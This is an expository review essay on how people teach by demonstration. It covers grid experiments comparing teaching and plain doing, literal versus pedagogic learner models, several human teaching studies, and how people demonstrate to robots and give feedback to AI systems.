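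Looping makes sense only if the penalty per step is small, and the colored-tile task has no step penalty. Milli and Dragan's formula adds the learner's gain in belief to the ordinary reward. Suppose a literal learner starts out 50% sure that purple is safe, and thinks each visit to purple is twice as likely if it is. His belief rises to 67% after one visit, 80% after two and 89% after three. If convincing him completely is worth 10 points to the demonstrator, the second visit is worth 1.3 points to her and the third 0.9. With no step penalty, she should go back and forth for as long as the rules allow. A return visit takes two steps, so with a penalty of half a point per step she loses one point each time, and she should go back once and then stop. With a penalty of one point per step, she shouldn't go back at all.

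Choosing the clearer of two equally long routes adds no steps, so that behavior should carry over to tasks where steps are heavily penalized. People still taught in the jumper-tile task, where each step lost them a point, so teaching itself doesn't require penalty-free steps.

Finally, communication in the grid tasks goes one way. Repeating herself makes sense for the demonstrator because she has only one chance to remove her partner's doubts, whereas in a conversation she could wait for a question. Chen, Palacci and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, ran two online experiments with 312 adults and found that teachers chose examples to suit what learners already knew, then adjusted them in response to feedback. The showing formula cannot account for these adjustments because it predicts a whole demonstration at once.

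### Teaching a rectangle and teaching a machine

Teachers came close to the best possible choice in the rectangle game. In Shafto and colleagues' experiment, 18 undergraduates each placed pairs of points for 30 rectangles. Roughly 85% of the points they put inside a rectangle fell in its corners, compared with 44% expected by chance. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's area-adjusted figures.) Almost all the points they put outside were close to the edge. But the learner already knew that the answer was a rectangle, so the teachers didn't have to rule out circles or triangles.

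Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, removed that kind of knowledge. They told 20 Mechanical Turk workers how a pictured machine worked: it lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on top, whatever other blocks were there. Each worker then made between 3 and 20 examples to teach a learner who knew nothing about the machine. These teachers made 8.2 examples on average, and their mean confidence that they would succeed was 6.05 out of 7. Ten new people saw each teacher's examples (200 people in all) and judged whether each of the 31 possible combinations of the five blocks would turn the machine on.

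Only half of the learners came within one error of a perfect score. The other half were right 70.6% of the time. Aboody and colleagues take this as a sign of partial learning because guessing would give 50%. But the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations, so someone who answered "off" every time would have scored 74%, and many learners in this half may have learned very little.

Either the teachers' examples were poor, or they were good but addressed too few of the learners' ideas. To find out which, the researchers gave the examples to a computer model of an ideal learner and varied which rules the model could infer.

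They started with simple rules, in which one block, two blocks together, or either of two blocks turns the machine on. (The paper counts 30 of these, although a direct count gives 25.) For 15 of the 20 teachers (75%), the model assigned the right rule a probability of at least 95% based on the teacher's examples. Simple rules are fairly easy to identify this way. For example, if a teacher shows that B and E together turn the machine on but neither does alone, "B and E together" is the only simple rule that fits.

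The researchers then added rules that mix "and" with "or", for a total of 120. The model now learned the right rule from only 5 of the 20 teachers. The three examples in the illustration are no longer enough, because they also fit "B together with either E or C" and "B and E together, or C alone". A teacher has to rule these out, for example by showing that B and C together do nothing. Most teachers evidently didn't consider that a learner might suspect C.

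Aboody and colleagues conclude that the teachers chose informative examples but underestimated how many possibilities learners had in mind. The first conclusion is a little generous. Three examples are enough to settle any rule built from "and" and "or". If the rule is "B and E", for instance, the teacher can show that B and E alone turn the machine on, that all the blocks except E leave it off, and that all the blocks except B leave it off. The average teacher gave more than twice that many, so the main problem was which ones she chose.

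The simulation also can't show that real learners failed for the same reason as the model. When the researchers asked learners to explain the machine, 42 named the wrong combination of blocks, but 45 had a different kind of idea, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks had to spell an English word. Neither set of rules in the simulation includes ideas like these.

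The second study tested the diagnosis on people. Another 200 learners first saw how two other machines worked, then saw the same examples. One of those two machines needed a particular block out of three, and the other needed three blocks out of six. The share of learners who explained the target machine correctly rose from 52% to 75%, and their average score on the 31 combinations rose from about 85% to 92%. The number with the wrong kind of idea fell from 45 to 7, while the number who named the wrong combination only fell from 42 to 39.

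The teachers' examples were identical in both studies, so the learners' starting ideas made the difference. A quarter of the learners still failed even with the extra machines, and it is less certain what those machines taught the others. The machines ruled out spelling and distance, but the second was also an example of blocks that work only together, which is the right type of rule.

These results matter for claim 3, that teaching helps learners. Observers in the grid experiments had even more help than the learners who had seen the extra machines, because the questions they answered listed every possibility. A Show demonstration might help much less if the observer didn't know that color was what mattered.

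Assuming that the examples came from a helpful teacher also made little difference to the simulated learner. At the 95% threshold, this let it learn from 15 teachers instead of 13 with the simple rules, and from 5 instead of 2 with the larger set. At a 50% threshold, the assumption made no difference.

Two-way communication doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Aboody and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which college students tutored eighth graders about the human circulatory system for one and a half to two hours. Although they could talk freely and ask questions, the tutors sometimes missed misconceptions during the sessions, and afterwards they still tended to overestimate how much their students knew. Stanciu reports that they rarely asked how a student had arrived at a wrong answer. She also cites a 2011 review by Kurt VanLehn, which found that human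 tutors in science and mathematics had no meaningful advantage over computer tutoring systems.

### Two teaching tasks, two verdicts

Some experiments find nearly optimal teachers and others find poor ones. Stanciu repeated one of each kind in Budapest to find out why.

The first was a task from Shafto and colleagues' paper. Participants looked at 27 cards with lines of different lengths and chose three to teach somebody how the lengths were distributed. The teaching model favors one short line, one medium and one long. About half of the original 28 students chose such a set, as did about half of Stanciu's 20 participants. She changed little besides the language and the outline around each line, so this is close to a direct replication by an independent team. Like the necklace study, it supports claim 2 but had no Do condition.

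The second task came from a 2011 study in which Khan and colleagues asked people to teach a robot which objects a person can grasp. Stanciu's 24 participants sorted 26 pictures, for example from quiet to loud, and chose where "loud" began. They then labeled some of the pictures so that another person could find the boundary. Two labels are enough, one on each side of the boundary. Participants used 3.84 on average, and their labels showed exactly where the boundary was in only about 57% of trials.

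Stanciu thought people might choose labels better if they could use only a few, so she repeated the trials with exactly two allowed. People did worse with two labels, which left about five boundaries possible on average, compared with about two when they could use as many as they liked. Only 11 of the 24 participants ever found the best pair.

Stanciu attributes the different conclusions to how abstract the tasks were and how complex the pictures were, but in her own test, people did not teach the boundary significantly better for plain properties such as size and color than for abstract ones such as loudness.

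Part of the contrast probably comes from the scoring. In the line task, any set with one short, one medium and one long line counts as a match. Under the researchers' cutoffs, 540 of the 2,925 possible sets (18%) qualify. In the boundary task, only 1 of the 325 possible pairs is the best one. Half of the participants matched the model in the line task, which is well above chance, but the criterion was much easier to meet than in the boundary task.

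The two tasks may also require different thinking. Someone who wants to give a fair picture of the cards will pick a short, a medium and a long line without considering what a learner would infer. Stanciu raises this possibility and suggests that everyday teaching may rely on general conventions of this kind. The best pair in the boundary task, however, is obvious only to someone who asks what the learner still doesn't know.

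### When people teach better than the model

People fell short of the ideal in the machine and boundary tasks, but not in Ham and colleagues' necklace study. Teachers in that study had to convey three short bead patterns with a single necklace of ten beads in two colors. There are 220 possible sets of three patterns, and a necklace that fits one set usually fits others. In one of the paper's examples, a good necklace fits 13 wrong sets and a worse one fits 46. Necklaces that fit fewer wrong sets rank higher under the teaching model, and they also tend to be simpler than a random valid necklace.

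People made even simpler necklaces, and learners did best with these. Learners recovered more of the patterns from them than from the model's necklaces, and the new necklaces they made were closer to correct. Even so, they recovered only about one pattern in three on average, slightly less than an ideal learner could recover from a single random example.

The model accounts for which patterns each necklace could contain, but not for how people read necklaces. To teach 00, 100 and 101 (where 0 and 1 stand for the two colors), people tended to make 0010010100, in which the three patterns follow one another from the left. The model rated 1000000101 higher, where extra beads separate the patterns. A version of the model that assumes learners read from left to right fit the teachers' choices better than the standard model.

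The teaching model can therefore overestimate how well people teach when learners have ideas that the teachers don't foresee, and underestimate it when teachers know something about learners that the researchers left out of the model. Both errors come from the researchers' description of the learner, which is easy to write for a grid with eight possible answers and very hard to write for a lesson on the circulatory system.

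Another assumption is that teachers only show things that are true. *Talk at CogSci 2026*, the abstract of a conference presentation, describes a model in which a good teacher sometimes teaches something false. Bohr's model of the atom is wrong, but it may bring a student with limited capacity closer to the truth than an accurate account would. The grid and necklace tasks can't show whether people teach this way, because their rules don't allow false examples.

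### Tasks are samples too

A study that tests everyone on the same grid can't support a claim about teaching in general, no matter how many people it tests. Other kinds of research have the same problem.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized researchers for testing small sets of words and drawing conclusions about language, as though a new set of words was bound to give the same result. Tal Yarkoni extended this criticism to tasks, experimenters and settings in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022). He argues that psychologists' conclusions are usually much broader than their statistics justify.

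The necklace study shows how much this can matter. Because the analysis treats the 18 sets of patterns as a sample, the test of whether people's necklaces are simpler than the model's has only about 17 degrees of freedom, despite the 151 teachers. The average difference was 0.32 on their scale of complexity, with a standard error of 0.057. This implies that the difference varied from one set of patterns to another with a standard deviation of up to 0.057 × √18 ≈ 0.24. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the proportion of sets for which people's necklaces are *not* simpler than the model's is up to

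$$P(\text{difference}<0)=\Phi\left(-\frac{0.32}{0.24}\right)\approx 0.09$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. If the researchers had used a single set of patterns, they would have had up to a 1 in 11 chance of picking one that pointed the wrong way. More teachers would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

Results probably vary more between different kinds of task than between 18 versions of one task. In a 2020 project led by Justin Landy, 15 research teams independently designed studies to test the same five hypotheses, on topics such as moral judgment and negotiation. The organizers then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the different versions. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

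Researchers can also vary the features of an experiment at random. Beth Baribault and colleagues did this in 2018 when they repeated a study of subliminal priming, and they recommend the method for replications in general. It would suit the grid experiments well, because a program could draw a new grid for each participant and vary the number of colors, the penalty for each step and the time limit. Researchers could then estimate the average difference between Show and Do across many tasks and see which features it depends on. If the calculation about step penalties is right, for example, looping should decline quickly as the penalty rises, but the choice of clearer routes should not.

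An average like this covers only the kinds of task the researchers thought to include. Varying the grid size or step price in the game does not cover a task like a two-hour tutoring session.

### The case for simple tasks

Researchers who use simple tasks often aren't trying to imitate everyday life. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended this approach in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth "mother" even when a wire one provided the milk. The setup was unlike anything in the wild, but the result still counted against the theory that infants become attached to whoever feeds them.

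The jumper-tile task is useful in the same way. Ho and colleagues set the penalty for every step and the chance that a jump would succeed, so they could work out what two teaching models predicted and compare them. In a kitchen or a classroom, a person might take a risk for many reasons. Ham and colleagues similarly justify allowing only one necklace, saying that it isolates what teachers care about most when they choose an example.

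Aboody and colleagues' machine is also a toy task, and it revealed a failure that the grid experiments had missed. They designed it to be harder than the rectangle game, in which teachers make few mistakes, but simpler than tutoring sessions, which are so long and varied that it is hard to tell why they go wrong. Teachers can fail with the machine, and it is simple enough for a model to help explain why.

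A simple task gives strong evidence that people *can* do something, but much weaker evidence about how often or how well they do it elsewhere. The risky jumps suggest that people can choose an action for what a learner will infer from it, and the artificial setting doesn't weaken that conclusion. Researchers could learn more about how this ability carries over by making the grid task slightly harder, for example by not telling the partners that color matters. The Show group would then have to teach them that as well as which colors are safe, and if the group were as overconfident as the machine's teachers, many of their partners would fail to learn it.

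## How much do teachers differ, and what does that do to a learner that assumes they teach?

On average, the Show group in the colored-tile task taught more than the Do group, but an AI system that learns from demonstrations usually learns from one person at a time. If that person isn't teaching, a system that assumes she is will infer too much from her actions. Milli and Dragan used the colored-tile demonstrations to estimate how often people don't teach and how much that matters.

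### How many people in the Show group were teaching?

Milli and Dragan checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model gave each participant's moves the higher probability. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the Do group, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of the Show group. These figures correspond to 26 of 29 people and 21 of 30. The total is one more than Ho and colleagues analysed, and the extra person is probably someone they had excluded.

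So nine people whom the experimenters had asked to teach looked as though they were just playing. In such a small group, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. The method also makes mistakes, since three people in the Do group looked like teachers although they had nobody to teach. Suppose it mislabels one person in ten in both directions, and a share x of the Show group wasn't teaching. The share that looks as though it was just playing should then be 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), which equals the observed 30% when x is 25%.

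Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which everyone does some of both. At each step, the person takes her move from the pedagogic model with probability w and from the literal model otherwise:

$$P(a\mid s,R)=w\,P_{\text{pedagogic}}(a\mid s,R)+(1-w)\,P_{\text{literal}}(a\mid s,R)$$

The value of w that best fitted the Show group as a whole was 0.5, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people taught half the time. Even w = 0.01 and w = 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model, because a pure model fits badly if a person makes just a few moves to which it gives almost no probability. For example, if the literal model gives a return to a purple tile a probability of 0.001 and the pedagogic model gives it 0.5, the mixture with w = 0.01 gives it about 0.006, six times as much as the literal model. Five such moves raise the likelihood by a factor of more than 7,000, while each ordinary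 move lowers it by at most 1%. A few odd moves may therefore explain much of the mixture's better fit.

When the researchers estimated w separately for each person, the values fell into two loose clusters. This could mean there are two types of people, but too little data can also produce the same pattern. If only one of a person's moves distinguishes the two models, the best estimate of w is always 0 or 1, even if her true weight is in between.

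### Which mistake is worse?

A designer who doesn't know whether users will teach can build a pedagogic learner, which assumes they will, or a literal learner, which assumes they won't. Either assumption may be wrong, but Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic learner facing a literal person never does better than a literal learner facing a pedagogic person.

The proof covers any game in which the person and the learner get the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the learner's conclusion. Write U(H, L) for the payoff when person H meets learner L, with the subscript 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. The proof needs two assumptions:

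- Each learner is the best possible one for the person it expects. No learner does better than L₀ with H₀, or better than L₁ with H₁.
- Trying to teach doesn't backfire. With the literal learner, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal person.

It follows that

$$U(H_1,L_1)\;\ge\;U(H_1,L_0)\;\ge\;U(H_0,L_0)\;\ge\;U(H_0,L_1)$$

The outer two inequalities come from the assumption about learners, and the middle one from the assumption about teaching. The teacher can be clumsy or irrational, as long as she does no worse than someone who isn't trying to teach.

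The grass example from the first section shows how large the differences are in one case. The table gives the probability that each learner assigns to the truth, as a geometric mean over many walks, if grass is allowed half of the time.

| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 71% | 73% |
| Literal person | 62% | 60% |

Here it matters much more whether the person teaches than what the learner assumes about her.

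The theorem compares pairs that include different people, but a designer can choose only the learner. For that choice, the theorem guarantees that the literal learner has the better worst case, because both learners do worst with a literal person and the literal learner does at least as well with her. Which learner is better on average depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, the pedagogic learner gains 0.0273 on the logarithmic scale when the person teaches and loses 0.0365 when she doesn't. It is therefore the better choice if the share of people who teach is above

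$$\frac{0.0365}{0.0273+0.0365}\approx 57\%$$

By this standard, a group in which 70% of people teach would justify the pedagogic learner.

### The pedagogic learner on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan had each learner guess which of the eight sets of rules was true. With the real Show group, the literal learner guessed right slightly more often than the pedagogic learner, although the theorem implies that a pedagogic learner should do best with people who teach.

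The difference was not statistically significant, and with only about 30 demonstrators the study could easily have missed a small advantage for either learner. But the conditions favored the pedagogic learner, because the experimenters had told people to teach, and Milli and Dragan set the models' parameters to the values that Ho and colleagues had found best fit these same demonstrations. If assuming that people teach doesn't help here, it is probably even less useful with people who weren't told to teach.

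The result is consistent with the theorem because the pedagogic learner is the best one for demonstrators who follow the pedagogic model, and the people in the Show group didn't follow it exactly. When Milli and Dragan simulated demonstrators who did, the pedagogic learner did better than the literal one.

Differences between people explain part of the gap. When the researchers simulated a Show group in which only 70% of demonstrators followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. In another simulation, the pedagogic learner was right 97% of the time when every demonstrator had the same weight, w = 0.5, but only 90% of the time when each had the weight estimated for one of the real participants.

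Variation matters because the pedagogic learner performs well with people who teach some of the time but poorly with people who hardly teach. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that its accuracy is 99% with people who always teach, 97% with people who teach half the time and 81% with people who never teach. If everyone teaches half the time, its accuracy is 97%. If half of the people always teach and the other half never do, its accuracy is 90%, although the average amount of teaching is the same.

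At 90%, the pedagogic learner would still have been more accurate than the literal learner, so this variation can't fully explain why the pedagogic learner lost its advantage on the real demonstrations. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest of the loss to "unknown unknowns", other ways in which people depart from the model.

### A better prediction can lead to a worse inference

Giving the learner a better model of people did not improve its accuracy in Milli and Dragan's test. They replaced the pedagogic learner's model with the equal mixture, which had predicted the Show group's moves far better than the pedagogic model did.

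They use a small example to show how this can happen. There are two possible goals, A and B, and three possible actions. In nine observations, people with goal A chose action 1 twice and action 2 once, and people with goal B chose action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Two models of these people agree about goal A but not about goal B.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
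| Goal B, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The observed actions have probability (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ under model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ under model 2, so they are four times as probable under model 1.

Now suppose a learner has to infer each person's goal from the action, and initially thinks that A and B are equally likely. Actions 1 and 3 reveal the goal with certainty under both models, so only the three cases of action 2 matter. Under model 1, action 2 is equally likely for both goals, so the learner gives the true goal a probability of 1/2 each time, or (1/2)³ = 1/8 for all three. Under model 2, the learner gives goal A a probability of 1/3 and goal B 2/3. Goal A was the true one once and goal B twice, so the total is

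$$\frac13\times\left(\frac23\right)^2=\frac{4}{27}\approx0.148$$

This is higher than 1/8, so the model that predicts worse infers better. (The paper prints the exponent as 3 instead of 2. That would give 8/81, which is less than 1/8 and would contradict the claim, so it appears to be an error.)

The example depends on the learner's starting probabilities. Model 1 describes people's behavior exactly, since its probabilities match the nine observations. It infers goals less accurately than model 2 only because the learner assumes the two goals are equally common, when B is twice as common as A. With the correct starting probabilities, model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 would score 16/125 (0.128). In the colored-tile task, each set of rules came up once per person, so the learner was right to start with equal probabilities, and the problem must have had a different cause.

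A model can also predict well because it captures habits that reveal nothing about the goal. Suppose people go up before they go right 90% of the time, whatever the rules are, and step on purple 60% of the time if it is safe and 40% if it isn't. One model has the first habit right but puts the figures for purple at 80% and 20%. Another has purple right but treats up and right as equally likely to come first. The first model predicts people's moves better, with a geometric mean probability of 0.33 per round compared with 0.26, but it makes the learner overconfident about purple. A learner using it gives the truth a geometric mean probability of 46%, which is worse than ignoring the evidence and staying at 50%. A learner using the second model gives the truth 51%.

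Researchers could fit models directly for how well they infer goals, but Milli and Dragan note that this is harder to compute because it requires summing probabilities over every possible reward function. They also suggest making systems easier for people to teach, which might favor simpler learners.

### Teachers who reason and teachers who follow rules of thumb

Teachers also differ in how they decide what to show. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* reports three experiments on when people reason about the learner and when they use rules of thumb. Harootonian and colleagues describe the task, which they reused with language models.

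The task uses a diagram of circles with lines between them. A learner starts at the top, moves down along the lines, and collects the points in each circle he visits. He knows only some of the lines. The teacher sees all the lines and the path he took, and can reveal one line before he tries again.

In an example from the instructions, the learner collects 2, 1 and 1 points, although a line leads from his second circle to a final circle worth 3. He must not know about that line, or he would have taken it. Revealing it raises his total from 4 to 6.

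A teacher can find this line without thinking about the learner. The study's main rule of thumb is to reveal the line whose two ends have the most points in total, which here is the same line, with 1 + 3 points. But suppose the learner had collected 3, 3 and 0 points and missed a final circle worth 2. A teacher following the rule would then reveal the line between the two 3-point circles, which would teach the learner nothing because he has just used it.

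In the first experiment, each person taught 40 learners and received no feedback. The researchers scored each choice by its expected benefit to the learner, as a fraction of the best possible choice's benefit. The distribution of people's average scores had two peaks, which fits a mixture of better teachers who reason about the learner and worse ones who use rules of thumb. This is stronger evidence for two kinds of teacher than the clusters in the colored-tile data, because each person made 40 choices and the two kinds differed in how well they taught.

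The division may not be sharp. In *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, an earlier conference abstract on the same kind of task, Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024) describe teachers as blending both strategies, with reasoning about the learner most evident in the best teachers.

People also switched strategies when the task changed. In the third experiment, they taught 15 times for training and then 5 more times as a test. During training, the rule of thumb led some people to the best line and others to a bad one. In the test, it led everyone to a bad one. People who had trained where the rule worked relied on it more and taught worse in the test. Nobody received feedback, but the others may have moved away from the rule because they could see that it often picked a line the learner already knew.

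Some participants also had to mark three lines before each training choice. Marking lines that the learner probably didn't know made people better teachers, and the improvement lasted into the test, when they no longer had to mark any. Marking lines next to large numbers encouraged the rule of thumb and could make their teaching worse. With either kind of marking, it no longer mattered which diagrams people had trained on.

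In a workshop abstract also titled *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, Harootonian, Niv and colleagues call the individual differences "robust" and suggest that people use rules of thumb to avoid mental effort. The effect of the extra step fits this suggestion, since the step spares people part of the reasoning.

These two kinds of teacher don't correspond to literal and pedagogic demonstrators, because someone who follows a rule of thumb is still trying to teach. Someone who steps on every safe color exactly once, for example, fits neither model. Milli and Dragan's comparison would classify her as whichever type fit better, and a learner that considered only those two types would misinterpret her. Such people could be among the "unknown unknowns" in the Show data.

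Good teaching doesn't prove that someone is reasoning about the learner. In Harootonian and colleagues' 2026 study, most of the language models scored about as well as the better human teachers, and the model of a teacher who reasons about the learner fitted their choices best. The researchers caution that a language model might have learned a sophisticated rule that produces the same choices. The same could be true of some people. In new online studies, participants who use chatbots could also make the group of teachers who reason about the learner seem larger than it is.

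### A trait, a strategy or noise?

If a person's teaching style is a stable trait, a system could learn it once. If it is a strategy the person chooses to suit the task, the system would have to learn it again whenever the task changed. If the differences between teachers are mostly noise, the system might as well use the same model for everyone.

The training experiment shows that strategy explains at least part of the difference between teachers, since people taught differently depending on which diagrams they had seen. *The influence of children's theory of mind and sibling relationship quality*, a study of Chinese families with two children, provides some evidence for a trait. Children who were better at judging what others think used more cognitive strategies and gave more positive feedback when teaching a sibling. This was true in both a mathematical or spatial task and a language task,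 as you would expect from a trait. But these abilities are still developing in children, so the result may not apply to adults.

Teachers also adapt to their learners, which makes a stable style harder to detect. Chen, Palacci and colleagues' *Ask or Tell* models a teacher who is unsure what a student knows and has to choose between asking questions and giving instructions. In its two experiments, people helped a student build a tower of colored blocks and adapted to that student. A teacher might ask questions until she knows what the student is missing, then tell him. She is following one strategy throughout, but to researchers who looked only at the beginning and the end, she would seem to have changed her style.

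Eight rounds per person are not enough to measure individual differences reliably. Suppose someone is watching walkers in the grass example and already knows that grass is allowed. A literal person takes the grass half of the time and a pedagogic one three quarters of the time. Each time a walker takes the grass, the odds that she is pedagogic are multiplied by 1.5, and each time she takes the pavement, they are halved. If she is in fact pedagogic, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

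$$0.75\ln 1.5+0.25\ln 0.5\approx0.13$$

per walk. After eight walks, the odds are typically about 2.8 to 1, so the observer would be about 74% sure. It would take about 23 walks to be 95% sure. A path across a grid has many steps and so provides more information than one walk, but some rounds provide very little. If all three colors are dangerous, for instance, there is no safe color for a teacher to visit.

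Adding rounds to a single session would make the measurement more precise, but would not separate a lasting style from how attentive someone was that day or which strategy she happened to adopt. For that, researchers need to test the same people more than once. Suppose that scores vary between people with variance $V_p$, between one person's sessions with variance $V_s$, and between rounds with variance $V_r$. With $k$ rounds per session, the correlation between people's average scores in two sessions is

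$$r=\frac{V_p}{V_p+V_s+V_r/k}$$

If $V_p$ and $V_s$ are both 1 and $V_r$ is 8, eight rounds per session give a correlation of 0.33 between sessions. With 40 rounds it rises to 0.45, and even with unlimited rounds it can't exceed 0.5, because half of the variation that is stable within a session doesn't carry over to the next. If 100 people came back for a second session, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.33 would be about 0.18, small enough to distinguish a moderately stable trait from no stable trait.

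The second session could also use a different task. If the people who reason about the learner in the diagram task also choose the most informative paths in a grid, their style probably isn't specific to one game. Participants should play a few rounds before hearing about a learner. Each person in the standard experiment is in only one condition, so nobody knows how the Show participants would have played if they hadn't been teaching. Some of them may cross purple tiles even when they aren't teaching.

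### Can a system work out how each person teaches?

A system doesn't have to decide in advance whether people teach. It can treat each person's teaching style as something else to learn. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a driver who slows down in front of an autonomous car. She may be teaching it to slow down too, or signaling that it should pass. Their robot keeps a probability for every combination of goal and teaching style, and updates all of them after each action:

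$$P(R,\phi\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid s,R,\phi)\cdot P(R,\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ is the person's style. In one example, a person points at a screw to help a robot sort short screws from long ones. A careful teacher tends to point at the longest of the short screws, which shows where the boundary is, while a casual one points at any short screw.

In a simplified version, there are four screws, numbered from shortest to longest. Either the first two count as short or all four do. The robot starts out thinking that both answers are equally likely, and that the person is equally likely to be careful or casual. She points at screw 2. If two screws are short, a careful teacher would always do this and a casual one would do it half of the time. If all four are short, a careful teacher would never do it and a casual one would do it a quarter of the time. The robot's probability that two screws are short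 is therefore

$$\frac{1+\tfrac12}{1+\tfrac12+0+\tfrac14}\approx86\%$$

and its probability that she is careful is 57%.

Next she points at screw 1. A careful teacher would never do this, so the robot concludes that she is casual. It gives her first choice less weight, and its probability that two screws are short falls to 80%. A robot that assumed everyone was careful would have been certain after the first screw and unable to explain the second.

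Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 people in their version of the screw task. Their robot sorted more screws correctly than robots that assumed everyone had the same style, and did better than one that knew how common each style was but never learned about the individual. Even when it started with a wrong estimate of how common each style was, it eventually did about as well as a robot that knew each person's style.

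Another test used grids with 64 squares. The simulated people had styles from −1 to +1, depending on whether they favored nearby squares with low or high rewards. Each of the nine versions of the task had 100 people, and the versions differed in how noisy people were and how many features affected the reward. In every version, the robot that inferred style lost less reward than robots that assumed everyone was at −1 or at +1.

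These comparison robots are easy to outperform, since most of the simulated people were far from at least one extreme. A robot that assumed a style of 0 would have been a harder test, but Losey and O'Malley didn't include one. A style of 0 is the standard model of a person who acts nearly optimally, and it was also the average style in their simulations.

The simulated people were also drawn from the range of styles the robot knew about. The robot still did well when some of their moves were random, but random moves are a mild departure compared with a teaching strategy that isn't on its list. Losey and O'Malley acknowledge this risk and suggest using data from earlier users to expand the list. They also assume that a person's style never changes, which the training experiment with diagrams gives reason to doubt. They suggest the robot could gradually give less weight to old evidence.

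None of these tests used real people. Milli and Dragan tested a related idea on real demonstrations by giving the pedagogic learner the mixture model, but it didn't help. They describe this as estimating how pedagogic each person is, but the accuracy they report is for a learner that uses the same weight for everyone. A learner that estimated a separate weight for each person might do better, and the public data could be used to test this.

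Such a learner would also have trouble telling a person's goal from her style, because the same behavior can reflect either. Someone who keeps stepping on purple might be teaching that it is safe, or might just like purple. The colored-tile task rules out the second possibility, because the learner knows that no color is worth more than zero. Outside the laboratory, a system could start with a few tasks whose goals it has been given, so that any detour shows how the person teaches. This would work only if she taught the same way when the system hadn't been given the goal.

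## Do the findings hold for people who give demonstrations or feedback to AI systems?

The grid experiments didn't test claim 5, that people also teach when the learner is a machine. Whether they do may depend on the kind of input they give it. Some people demonstrate tasks to robots, and others reward or correct an agent while it acts. Annotators judge which of two AI outputs is better, and developers use these preference comparisons as training data. Users of an assistant just tell it what they want.

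| | Laboratory (Show condition) | Demonstrating to a robot | Rewarding an agent | Comparing outputs | Instructing an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the person? | Online worker playing a short game | Researcher, hired operator or novice | Online worker, or the agent's owner | Screened crowd worker, sometimes a chat user | Anyone with a task to hand over |
| What do they know about the learner? | It is a person who sees the same tiles | Little, unless they are experts | Only how it behaves | Almost nothing | What earlier conversations taught them |
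| Do they see it learn? | No | Often not until the recording is over | Yes, step by step | No | They see it respond, but may not see it learn |
| Do they choose the data? | Yes, the whole path | Partly, since researchers often set the task and scene | Only their reaction to what it does | Only the answer, not the pair | Yes, in their own words |
| What does an informative action cost? | Nothing, or a few points | Time, effort and perhaps a spoiled recording | Almost nothing | They have almost none to choose | A few more words |
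| Which laboratory assumption fails? | None | The learner works out a goal instead of copying movements | The learner treats what it sees as a message | The teacher can choose what to show | The teacher wants the learner to remember |

People who teach AI systems can differ in how much they know about the learner and how much control they have over the task. A roboticist who teaches her own robot knows far more about it than a novice does, and a chat user who picks the better of two answers chose the question.

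### Do people adapt to a robot?

People change their demonstrations when a robot reacts to them. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, asked 59 adults with almost no experience of robots to teach a humanoid robot eight everyday actions. The movement matters in some of these, such as cleaning a window with a sponge, while only the result matters in others, such as hanging up a phone. After each demonstration, the robot either copied the movement or moved the object straight to its final position. The person could then show the action again or move on.

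The researchers told participants that the robot would try to replicate their movements, but they had decided its responses in advance. People showed an action 1.56 times on average when the robot copied the movement and 2.64 times when it went straight to the end. They gave the most demonstrations (2.99) when the movement mattered and the robot ignored it. Judging from the averages, though, they also gave about 2.3 when only the result mattered and the robot achieved it without copying the movement, compared with 1.6 when it copied them. People apparently preferred the robot to copy them whatever the action.

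People also moved the object more slowly when the robot watched attentively (0.24 meters per second) than when it stared at a fixed point (0.32). Speeds did not differ significantly between the attentive robot and one that looked around at random, so people may have slowed down because the robot seemed alive, whether or not it seemed to understand. With about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between these two conditions.

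This is good evidence that people adjust their teaching to a machine. But because every participant had to teach, it does not show that people demonstrate an action differently from how they would normally do it. Comparing them with people who hung up the phone without teaching would have tested that.

### What do robot operators aim for?

People who record demonstrations for robots sometimes get instructions closer to the Do condition than to Show. *DexDirect* (2026) compared three ways to control a robot arm and hand. The researchers told ten people to complete as many successful repetitions of each task as they could in two minutes, or three for Jenga. An operator who slowed down to make a movement clearer would have scored worse. The study was testing the controls, but anyone who needs many demonstrations has a similar reason to ask for speed.

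Operators may also be right not to teach as people do in the grid experiments. Many robots learn by imitation, which means that they reproduce the movements in the recordings without working out why the person made them. If an operator goes back and forth over a spot to show that it is safe, a robot that copies her will go back and forth too. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people recorded 168 demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand, moving it with a joystick or using gestures, and the robot replayed each recording at least three times. Doing the task well is the best way to teach a learner like this. (The recordings come from a dataset that the researchers had used in another paper, so they aren't an independent sample.)

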